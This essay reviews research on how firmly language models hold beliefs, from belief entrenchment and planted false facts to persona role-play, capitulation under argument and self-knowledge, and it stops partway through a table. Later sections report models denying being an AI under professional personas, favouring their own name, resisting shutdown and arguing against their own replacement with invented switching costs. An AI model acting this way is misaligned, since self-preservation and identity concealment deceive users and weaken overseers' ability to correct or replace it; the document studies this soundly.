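Suppose output is ability times effort, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A confident person puts in an effort of 2, and a discouraged person an effort of 0.5. If each estimates their own ability by dividing output by effort, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the confident person and 2 for the discouraged one. The discouraged person therefore needs 16 results to estimate their ability as precisely as the confident person can from one. As a result, overconfident people correct their beliefs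 faster than underconfident people do. Lemoine shows that agents end up underconfident on average when greater effort does not increase the noise.

The opposite happens if greater effort makes results variable enough. If the standard deviation of the noise is the square of the effort, it is 4 for the confident person and 0.25 for the discouraged one. The errors in their estimates then swap, so the confident person learns slowly and overconfidence lasts longer. Lemoine points out that managers could use this to get more work out of employees by designing feedback that leaves them overconfident on average.

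## How firmly do language models hold what they say?

The economists gave the overconfident manager in their model a definite false belief. Nobody writes beliefs into a language model this way. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and developers usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. Before asking whether it protects beliefs about itself, we need to know whether it maintains any claim when given contrary evidence, and how to tell.

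In this research, a belief is a pattern of outputs. A model believes that cakes bake at 350°F if it says so when asked, uses that temperature in a recipe and keeps to it when someone objects. Researchers can measure the belief by asking the model for a probability, comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, or having a second model judge its text. They can do this without deciding whether a model has beliefs as people do.

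*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that the same piece of evidence could move a model's stated belief further when it came first, although the order of a fixed set of evidence should make no real difference to the final belief. In two pairs of models that differed only in whether they wrote out their reasoning, writing it out reduced this bias by about half a deciban, a factor of 1.12 in the odds.

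### Do beliefs drift further the way they lean?

To calculate the Martingale Score, their measure of belief entrenchment, He and colleagues fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The score is the slope M, which should be about zero for a coherent agent. If M is 0.1 and beliefs of 50% don't change on average, a belief of 80% tends to rise to 83% and one of 20% tends to fall to 17%. The published scores describe a single step of reasoning, and five steps at this rate would take a belief from 80% to 98%.

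He et al. tested GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events listed on the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, assessed opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some received no special instruction, some were told to doubt their first opinion, and some were told to argue only for it.

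With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for conference papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling models to doubt themselves barely helped: the average slope was 0.072, compared with 0.075 without any instruction. With debate, 12 of the 18 slopes for forecasts were negative and none was statistically significant, but all 18 for conference papers were positive, and most were larger than with step-by-step reasoning.

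Larger slopes were associated with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50% and lower for better forecasters. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a score just under 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score just over 0.25. These models were therefore poor forecasters even when their beliefs showed no drift. He and colleagues did not establish a link between slope and accuracy for conference papers.

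A positive slope does not necessarily mean that a model is dogmatic, but random measurement error cannot explain it, because such error makes the slope more negative. If a measurement overstates the starting belief by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower. For example, if true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, a coherent model would appear to have a slope of about −0.06.

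A more serious worry is the judge, GPT-4o, which supplied the probabilities and was instructed to give its own opinion as an independent observer. It received the whole chain of reasoning before estimating the belief at the start and at each step, so the conclusion could influence its starting figure. Suppose that reasoning moves beliefs by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the judge's starting figure includes a fifth of that movement. A coherent model would then seem to have a slope of 0.04, which is the average for forecasts. This error could even explain the link with accuracy, since larger unpredictable movements would produce both a larger false slope and worse forecasts.

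He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because the other judges did the task in the same way. *DERELAB* (2026) avoids the problem by using reasoning puzzles in which each new fact has a known correct effect. It treats the model's last answer as the model's prior, and compares the model's accuracy when new facts support that answer with its accuracy when they undermine it.

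A hasty first answer can also be too cautious, and further thought should then make the model more confident. But if such caution were the main cause, larger slopes should go with better forecasts.

The score also can't detect the most extreme dogmatism. A model that was certain of all its answers would never revise them, so its slope would be zero, the same as a coherent agent's. Slow updating doesn't raise the score either, and it can be reasonable. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes a Bayesian who gives 90% to one of five possibilities, then sees only inconclusive evidence and hardly changes their opinion for a long time.

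### Planting a false fact

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and test how firmly the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting such a belief, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. They stated the falsehood in the model's instructions, edited the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true.

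They then tested what they call *belief depth*. To see whether the belief generalised, they set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether it was robust, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

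Editing the network worked poorly throughout. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions used it in other tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Training on documents worked best, though the results depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Type of false claim | Example | Did the belief withstand challenge? | Could a strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes | No |
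| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its use of the law was closer to a habit of calculation than to a settled belief.

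Probes can make a model's belief in a claim look stronger or weaker than it is. An ordinary probe classified most claims from the instructions as true, although the model gave them up under pressure. The strict probe, which Slocum and colleagues ran on a smaller model, searched for any internal difference between planted falsehoods and truths. It may have relied partly on the style of the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A model can therefore represent a planted claim differently from a true one without disbelieving it.

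Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues told a second model, Qwen3-32B, to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still concluded that 450°F was best. This resembles a protected belief, because the model rejected the common advice and kept its answer. But its training had included thousands of documents supporting 450°F, so a coherent agent with the same history might also want more than an argument before changing its mind.

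### Do models believe what their characters say?

A model's *persona*, the character it speaks as, complicates these tests. A model playing Charles Darwin may say that an invisible ether carries light waves, but it could be saying this without believing it, as an actor might. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) adapted the depth tests to check this, using ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras as personas.

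The researchers wrote one of the character's false beliefs into the model's side of the conversation, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the belief. Separately, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They also measured how far training moved such claims on a probe's scale, where 0 is typical of statements the model treats as false and 1 is typical of statements it treats as true.

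For comparison, the researchers included a model with *emergent misalignment*. Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model endorse harmful views on other subjects. They tested this model on falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim | Shift on the probe |
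|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Longer character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The model trained on 300 answers played its parts well, giving details such as its character's name and birthplace in 98% of tests. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. It also defended 65% of the claims that both the character and modern science accept, so it wasn't backing down whenever someone objected. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play changes what a model says much more than what it treats as true.

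The longer training first taught the model to imitate answers that followed a written description of the character, then trained it on descriptions of itself as that character. The resulting model defended false claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but its claims moved less than half as far towards true on the probe. Even the misaligned model's claims moved only about a quarter of the way from false to true. The behavioural results are easier to interpret because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

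### Talking models out of plain truths

In those tests, most false claims had little support in the model's original training. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose claims that should be much harder to shift: the Earth is round, people landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. If models have anything like the beliefs at the centre of Quine's web, some of these claims should be among them.

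The researchers argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a program trained on text can know anything, used a model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They offered no evidence against the particular claims.

All 16 models gave way in at least some conversations. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship with the user were enough. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but yielded to longer arguments about the limits of their knowledge. They first conceded a general point, for example that their confidence only reflected their training, and later accepted that this point applied to the claim in question.

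A coherent agent would have had almost no reason to yield. If the agent starts out 99.9% sure that the Earth is round, it would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 999 against that belief to lower its confidence to 50%. A user who asks to be trusted would probably do so whatever shape the Earth was, so the request has a Bayes factor close to 1.

But the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as yielding if it suspended judgement, even if it never endorsed the falsehood. They ran each conversation five times and counted one failure as enough, so the result doesn't show how often models give way. They didn't try the method on people, who may say that the Earth is flat just to end an argument. They excluded answers that models explicitly presented as hypothetical, but a model could still have been playing along without saying so.

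In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) selected 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful speech that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and tried to persuade six other models of the wrong answers. After each of up to four persuasive messages, they asked the model the original question separately and left its answer out of the continuing conversation, which makes politeness a less likely explanation for any change in its answers.

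Models differed widely. In the basic version of the test, GPT-4o-mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one on 72% of questions, averaged over the three subjects. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did so on less than 4%. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49%, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 32%. Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner.

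Unlike the conversations about the shape of the Earth, these messages gave reasons for the wrong answer, and some included made-up statistics. A model that trusted the user therefore had some reason to change its answer, especially in medicine, where the models resisted least. The smallest model's behavior is harder to defend, because it usually changed its answer after the first message.

### Rigid alone, pliable in company

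Models that rarely reverse a conclusion in their own reasoning can thus abandon arithmetic when someone argues with them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in one experiment. The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. They let the model see its first answer in some trials and replaced it with a placeholder in others. A language model in such a test has no memory beyond the text it is given, so hiding the answer makes it start afresh, which no experimenter can do with a person.

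Gemma 3 12B, the main model, changed its answer in 13% of trials when the answer was visible to it and 33% when the answer was hidden. When it saw its answer and received no advice, it never changed the answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average.

A model that recalculates an answer and also counts seeing its earlier answer as support is using the same evidence twice. If it is 80% confident, its odds are 4 to 1, and counting its own answer as independent evidence of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But double counting doesn't fully explain the effect, which disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model, even though another model's answer should provide more new information than the model's own.

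Kumaran and colleagues also ruled out simple copying. In a task where the model had to choose which of two numbers was even, they sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the substituted wrong answers in 75% of trials and its own correct answers in 9%.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while its response to supporting advice was only about 10% too large. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 36%, so it would switch answers.

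A coherent agent choosing between two options should keep its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma needed far more confidence than that to keep its answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which a coherent agent keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

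An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should change nothing. The researchers had also told Gemma that the adviser had trained on the same data, which is a reason to give the advice even less weight, because the two might make the same mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice changed Gemma's answer in 85% of trials when the answer was hidden from the model and 39% when it was visible. They suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. Deference alone would not explain why models hold on to answers they can see, or why they don't also give too much weight to agreement. They therefore propose two separate mechanisms, a bias towards the model's own visible answer and an oversensitivity to contradiction.

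An answer in a model's side of a conversation need not reflect anything the model believed. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's reply to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. In all 22 models tested, most of the effect depended on a single direction in the network's internal activity. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect. In the models trained to follow instructions, removing a random direction left at least 75%.

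Some of this influence is reasonable. In Armstrong's main version, the model answered as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey, so the first answer was evidence about that person's opinions. But the experiment shows that words the model didn't generate can make its later answers look like they come from a consistent view.

These two mechanisms could explain why models seem rigid in some studies and pliable in others. When a model reasons alone, it reads its own earlier steps and nobody objects, so an early conclusion tends to survive. In an argument, it faces one objection after another and may give each too much weight. Once it concedes a point, that becomes one of its own earlier statements, which may make the next concession easier. The newer models that Sokol and colleagues tested gave way in this order, though nobody has measured the two mechanisms in such long conversations.

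GPT-4o has shown both entrenchment in its own views and deference to users. Its step-by-step reasoning had a positive Martingale slope in eight of nine combinations of subject and instruction, and it preferred answers it could see were its own. But in Sokol and colleagues' conversations, it agreed that the Earth is flat after a user asked it to trust their judgement over its own. It then described the sun moving in an arc overhead like a lamp across a ceiling.

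## Do beliefs about itself shape how a language model reads evidence?

A language model's claims about itself are harder to check than a claim that the Earth is flat, because an accurate claim may be true of most AI assistants and so reveal nothing about the model that made it. A model that says it will stand up to a pushy user may have no belief about itself in particular. If so, there is no such belief for evidence to change or for the model to protect.

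### Is the self-description about this model?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with their measured behaviour. The nine tests covered behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested six small and medium-sized models once each, and three of the most advanced models both with and without extended reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

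To score well, a prediction had to match how a model's behaviour varied between situations. In one test, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, which scores zero because the prediction is the same for every subject.

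The table shows the average correlations across models and tests.

| Information provided | Question about the model itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (an outside analyst) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

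Models predicted better when they had more information, but the other columns suggest that self-knowledge contributed little to the improvement. One question gives models the same information but asks about AI agents in general instead of themselves. A model with special knowledge of itself should do better when asked about itself. With the exact items, models did slightly worse when asked about themselves, though the difference could be due to chance.

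The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same behavioural record as the model under test. It may have done better partly because it was a stronger forecaster than the smaller models. But models predicted their own behaviour no better when given their own record than when given another model's.

Other models' answers about themselves also have an unfair advantage, because averaging several answers cancels some of the random error. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. The best predictor of a model's behaviour in the study was the average behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with it.

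Models differ in ways that self-knowledge could capture. In exam performance, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because most models do badly on the same subjects. In tests of whether an agent breaks its operator's policies, the figure was as high as 97%. Predictions made from the policy test items still correlated with the results at only 0.11 and 0.22, though these tests were harder to predict because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction.

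After the researchers controlled for what other models' behaviour could predict, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (0.12). This might reflect self-knowledge, or the model might just have read the items well.

Models were biased in their own favor when they predicted their own results. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the test predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. This gap shrank to 0.09 when the models saw the exact test items. In the exam test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

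It is unclear to what extent the models were hiding something they knew. Blandfort and Pawar tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. It revealed nothing that direct questions had missed, although Blandfort and Pawar caution that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The advanced models' direct self-reports were also not significantly more accurate than those of the smaller models.

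They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour to try to teach them self-knowledge. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved. As a result, each model partly described how it had behaved before the training.

### Answers that follow the prompt

If a model holds a belief about itself, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tested this on the final version of an OLMo 2 model with about one billion parameters. When asked whether it was conscious, the model answered no in 23 of 25 cases. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When the prompt asked for one word and no hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times.

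The model also wrote 25 diary entries as itself, and 24 of them described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. It could write as a machine when asked for the diary of a fictional AI, but only 12 of 25 entries had any AI content.

None of these prompts contained evidence about consciousness, so a coherent agent would have had no reason to change its answer. Šekrst traced the denials to the training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close match to OLMo's initial training text, and more than 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues it learned from later. Without the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, most of the trained self-description disappeared.

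Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence of a model's inner states than a trained claim to be conscious. The main lesson for protected beliefs is that this model repeats sentences about itself without a stable belief behind them. A much larger model with more training might have more stable beliefs, but the study does not test one.

An instruction can also make a model leave out a fact about itself that it otherwise states readily. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked 16 models how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned and what their limits were. With no persona, or as an AI assistant, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When the prompt gave them the persona of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, they did so in 36.2% of answers. Some described attending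 medical school and performing surgery for years.

The neurosurgeon persona had the lowest rate, so Diep tried several changes to its prompt.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers acknowledging an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

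The last sentence contains no evidence about whether the model is a surgeon, so if a false belief had caused the silence, permission to be honest should have made little difference. The result suggests that the model was following an instruction, which fits Sturgeon and colleagues' results for brief role-play training.

In a third of the answers, the model still did not mention being an AI, and a few models mentioned it less often when given permission. But none of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was human, so a model could have treated the permission as irrelevant. Nobody in the experiment disputed the models' stories.

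A conversation can also shift a persona without any such instruction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three models that tracks how closely they keep to their usual assistant character. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the assistant end, the models more often identified as something else. The models tended to drift in a similar way when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings or were emotionally vulnerable. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

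### Training a model to think little of itself

Researchers can train a clearer self-belief into a model. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self organise people's reactions. According to Beck, someone who believes they are incapable will notice different things, explain events differently and give up sooner. Cognitive behavioural therapy is based on this theory.

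The researchers chose six beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. For each belief, they produced about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as someone with that belief might respond. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then took ten models, with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained a separate version of each model on each set of reactions.

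Wu and colleagues used a questionnaire to test how far the belief had spread. It had 96 situations, 12 for each of eight kinds of response. Each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers calculated which of these replies each model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write its own. They averaged the probability over the words in each reply so that short replies had no advantage. Nine clinicians who did not know the intended answers had matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief.

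Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, on the five kinds of response that the training had not covered.

| Kind of response | Rise in choices of the trained belief, by model (points) | Counted in the main result? |
|---|---|---|
| General statements about oneself, and rules for living | 19–32 | Yes |
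| Coping with a situation | 8–22 | Yes |
| What one notices or remembers | 8–21 | Yes |
| Why an event happened | 10–24 | Yes |
| Feelings | 10–21 | No |
| How one takes evidence against the belief | 8–19 | No |

A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful language doesn't fully explain the result. Each belief shares its tone with two others, so a change of tone alone would give the trained belief a third of the choices with that tone, but it got between 46% and 52%. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not have the same effect.

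The rows on attention, memory and explanation are the most relevant to how a model reads evidence. They seem to show that a model's beliefs about itself change how it interprets the same event. But two other results make this less clear.

Wu and colleagues measured the probability of each reply in Llama 3.1 8B after the neutral prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from the reply's questionnaire score. This reduced the rise in score from about 22 points to 6, and the rise no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Most of the change was therefore a preference for certain replies in any context, and much less of it was a new response to particular events.

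The training also changed how the model judged someone else. The team rewrote the questionnaire to ask about someone called Jordan, who had never appeared in the training. Within each version of the training, judgements about Jordan changed by nearly as much as judgements about the model itself. For example, a model that learned to call itself incapable also came to judge Jordan incapable.

The training still changed behaviour in ways that fit the belief. Wu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and added "I don't know" as an option. They looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered correctly without that option.

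| Model | "I don't know" from the "incapable" version | From the "capable" version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 10–13% | 3–4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 4% |

Without the extra option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the training had not removed the knowledge. An agent that really thought itself incapable would have reason to abstain. If it also learned from its results, abstaining would keep it from giving the correct answers that could change its mind, as with Lemoine's discouraged person.

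None of this shows that the belief resists evidence, and Wu and colleagues state that they did not test responses to contrary evidence. The questionnaire did include items on how a person responds to evidence against a core belief, and the trained models shifted on them by 8 to 19 points. But Wu and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude these items, because two of the ten training questions were similar to them and appeared in 60 of the 343 training examples. The models may simply have learned to produce such replies.

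Two of their other measures come fairly close to testing this. When the researchers told models that their answers to mathematics problems were wrong, the "incapable" versions were 9 to 14 points more likely than the "capable" ones to stop instead of trying again. This criticism is evidence against what the "capable" models were trained to believe about themselves. But the researchers measured what the models did next, not whether they still rated themselves as capable.

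The other measure was how often models changed an answer when a user objected. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a negative self-belief did so 11 to 47 points more often than versions with the opposite belief. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the difference was about one point or less. The effect varies so much between models that it is hard to attribute to the self-belief.

A direct test would have to measure the self-belief before and after the evidence. Suppose a model thinks there is a 10% chance that it is accurate, where accurate means being right 80% of the time, as it did for the forecasting program, and guessing means being right 33% of the time. It then sees a record with eight correct answers out of ten. If it fully trusts the record, it should become about 92% sure that it is accurate. If it stays close to 10% and decides that somebody marked the answers wrongly, it is protecting its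 belief. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much it trusted the marking beforehand, so the researchers would need to measure that too.

### What a model takes "I" to mean

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models identify with by training five of them to give one of five answers to questions about who they were. A model could say it was its parameters (the numbers set during training), the process now running, its whole family of related models, its objective or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues, which stated what "I" referred to and when it would end but expressed no wishes or values.

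Hao and Ho then proposed ending each of these things in turn. On average, models rejected the proposal more often than before when it would end the thing they had learned to identify with. The increase ranged from 8 points for an objective to 52 for the running process. Their resistance to ending the other things fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so they did not become more protective in general.

In a further test, a maintainer proposed to shut each model down, delete its parameters and hand its work to another system. The table shows how often the models agreed.

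| What the model had learned to identify with | An identical copy takes over | An unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no such training) | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its objective | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |

The pattern makes sense given what each model had been trained to believe about itself. Shutting down one copy ends that running process but not a set of parameters that still exists elsewhere, so the same proposal had different implications for models with different self-beliefs.

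This still isn't resistance to evidence, because the models received no reason to doubt what they had learned about themselves. They mostly acted as if it were true. The dialogues had defined an ending without calling it bad, so the models' preference for survival was new. The tests also used hypothetical choices between listed options, so they don't show what a model would do if it had the power to act.

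Hao and Ho let the models adjust the training data for a successor. The data initially contained equal amounts of material for six self-beliefs. In 67% to 88% of answers, depending on the self-belief, the models increased the share that taught their own. In another test, though, models rarely chose to teach their self-belief to a successor that did not share the thing they identified with.

According to Hao and Ho, James Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *The consciousness cluster* that training models to say they were conscious was enough to change their preferences about shutdown, deletion, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Like Hao and Ho's own results, this shows that training a model to make a claim can change its related preferences. It does not show a model keeping a belief despite evidence against it.

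### Favouring whatever it is told it is

People's good opinion of themselves affects how they judge everything connected with them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) looked for the same effect in eight models. In their main task, the model had to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word in a list of good and bad words.

GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on its public website. The preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface, which doesn't include the model's identity in the prompt, so they could assign it an identity with one line.

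| What the prompt said | GPT-4o's answers that favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Nothing about identity | 53% |
| It was ChatGPT | 94% |
| It was Gemini | 0.2% |

The effect also appeared in practical judgements. When GPT-4o was told in its prompt that it was ChatGPT, it gave a job candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. It also rated a medical chatbot as safer when the chatbot ran on the model GPT-4o had been told it was.

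These differences are small but consistent, because GPT-4o's scores varied so little. They could be partly rational, since an agent with good evidence of its own quality might reasonably think better of a candidate who recognised that quality. But this doesn't explain why models that learned from the prompt that they were Kingo, an invented model, also favoured Kingo, although they had no evidence that it was any good.

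Lehr and colleagues also told models to be neutral and unbiased, but this barely reduced the bias. In the practical judgements, the estimated chance that a model would favour the option linked to itself fell from 65.6% to 64.9%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models weren't just playing a role. But a model imitating ChatGPT might still speak well of ChatGPT when told to be neutral, as a company's employees often do. Although the bias towards the self is hard to remove with an appeal to fairness, the identity behind it is easy to replace, so the models are not firmly protecting a belief about who they are.

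### When its own replacement is at stake

The closest match to a protective auxiliary assumption comes from judgements about whether to replace a model. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the scores of an old system and a slightly better new one. Each model judged the same 1,000 pairs twice, once as the old system and once as its proposed successor.

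The costs of switching can justify keeping an old system, but they are the same whether the model judging is the old system or the new one. The study therefore counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and replacing it when it was the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

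A model that answered at random would show this pattern in a quarter of cases. It would vote against its own side both times just as often, but that reverse pattern was extremely rare.

The models' explanations resemble the excuses an agent makes to protect a belief about itself. As the old system, a model would cite switching costs, operational risks or its own proven reliability, none of which appeared in the data. As the successor, it would dismiss the same costs and call a tiny improvement a critical advantage. A coherent agent could consider switching costs high or low, but its estimate should not depend on which system it is.

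Models contradicted themselves most when the new system's average score was less than two percentage points higher, and less often when a larger gap made the evidence stronger. So in most models, the preference for staying in place prevailed mainly when the right decision was debatable.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as a neutral outsider. When the gap between the systems was small, they often still preferred the old one, so concern about switching costs wasn't always invented. But overall, models agreed with their own neutral judgement more when playing the successor than when playing the old system. In the models with the highest rates, the verdicts given as the old system had little or no positive relation to the neutral ones.

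Part of the effect may be obedience, because the prompt gives the model a side, which it may argue for as a lawyer would. The researchers tested this by adding instructions to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3 30B.

| Added to the prompt | Version without extended reasoning | Version with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| A competitor will also answer | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
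| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

Instructing the model to accept replacement greatly reduced the inconsistency, as expected if the model was partly following its role. About a third of the judgements were still inconsistent in the version without extended reasoning. The reasoning version contradicted itself less in every comparison, but it also improved when told it was being evaluated, so some of its consistency may depend on recognising the test.

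A low rate doesn't prove that a model weighs the evidence well, either. A second experiment used real benchmark scores and the models' real names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had stronger scores, in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any model, including lower-scoring ones.

Six models also judged cases in which the old system was a known security risk that produced more malicious or vulnerable code than its replacement. They still contradicted themselves in 31% to 78% of cases, and again cited switching costs. The scenarios did not give those costs, so nobody could show that the models were wrong to mention them. If the prompt said that switching was free, a model with a fair concern about costs should accept replacement, while one protecting its position would need another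 objection.

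## What have models done when users disproved their claims about themselves?

Users sometimes test a model's excuses without meaning to, when they catch it in a false claim about itself and keep arguing.

A model might keep defending such a claim for four reasons. It may have a strong prior and good grounds to suspect the user. It may be improvising a character from the human writing it learned from, and so say what a person would say in its place. Its training may have rewarded answers that looked satisfying, whether or not they were true. Or its belief may be protected against every kind of evidence, as under a dogmatic prior. All four can produce the same words in the middle of an argument, but how the argument ends should depend on which reason applies.

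| Explanation | What should end the false claim |
|---|---|
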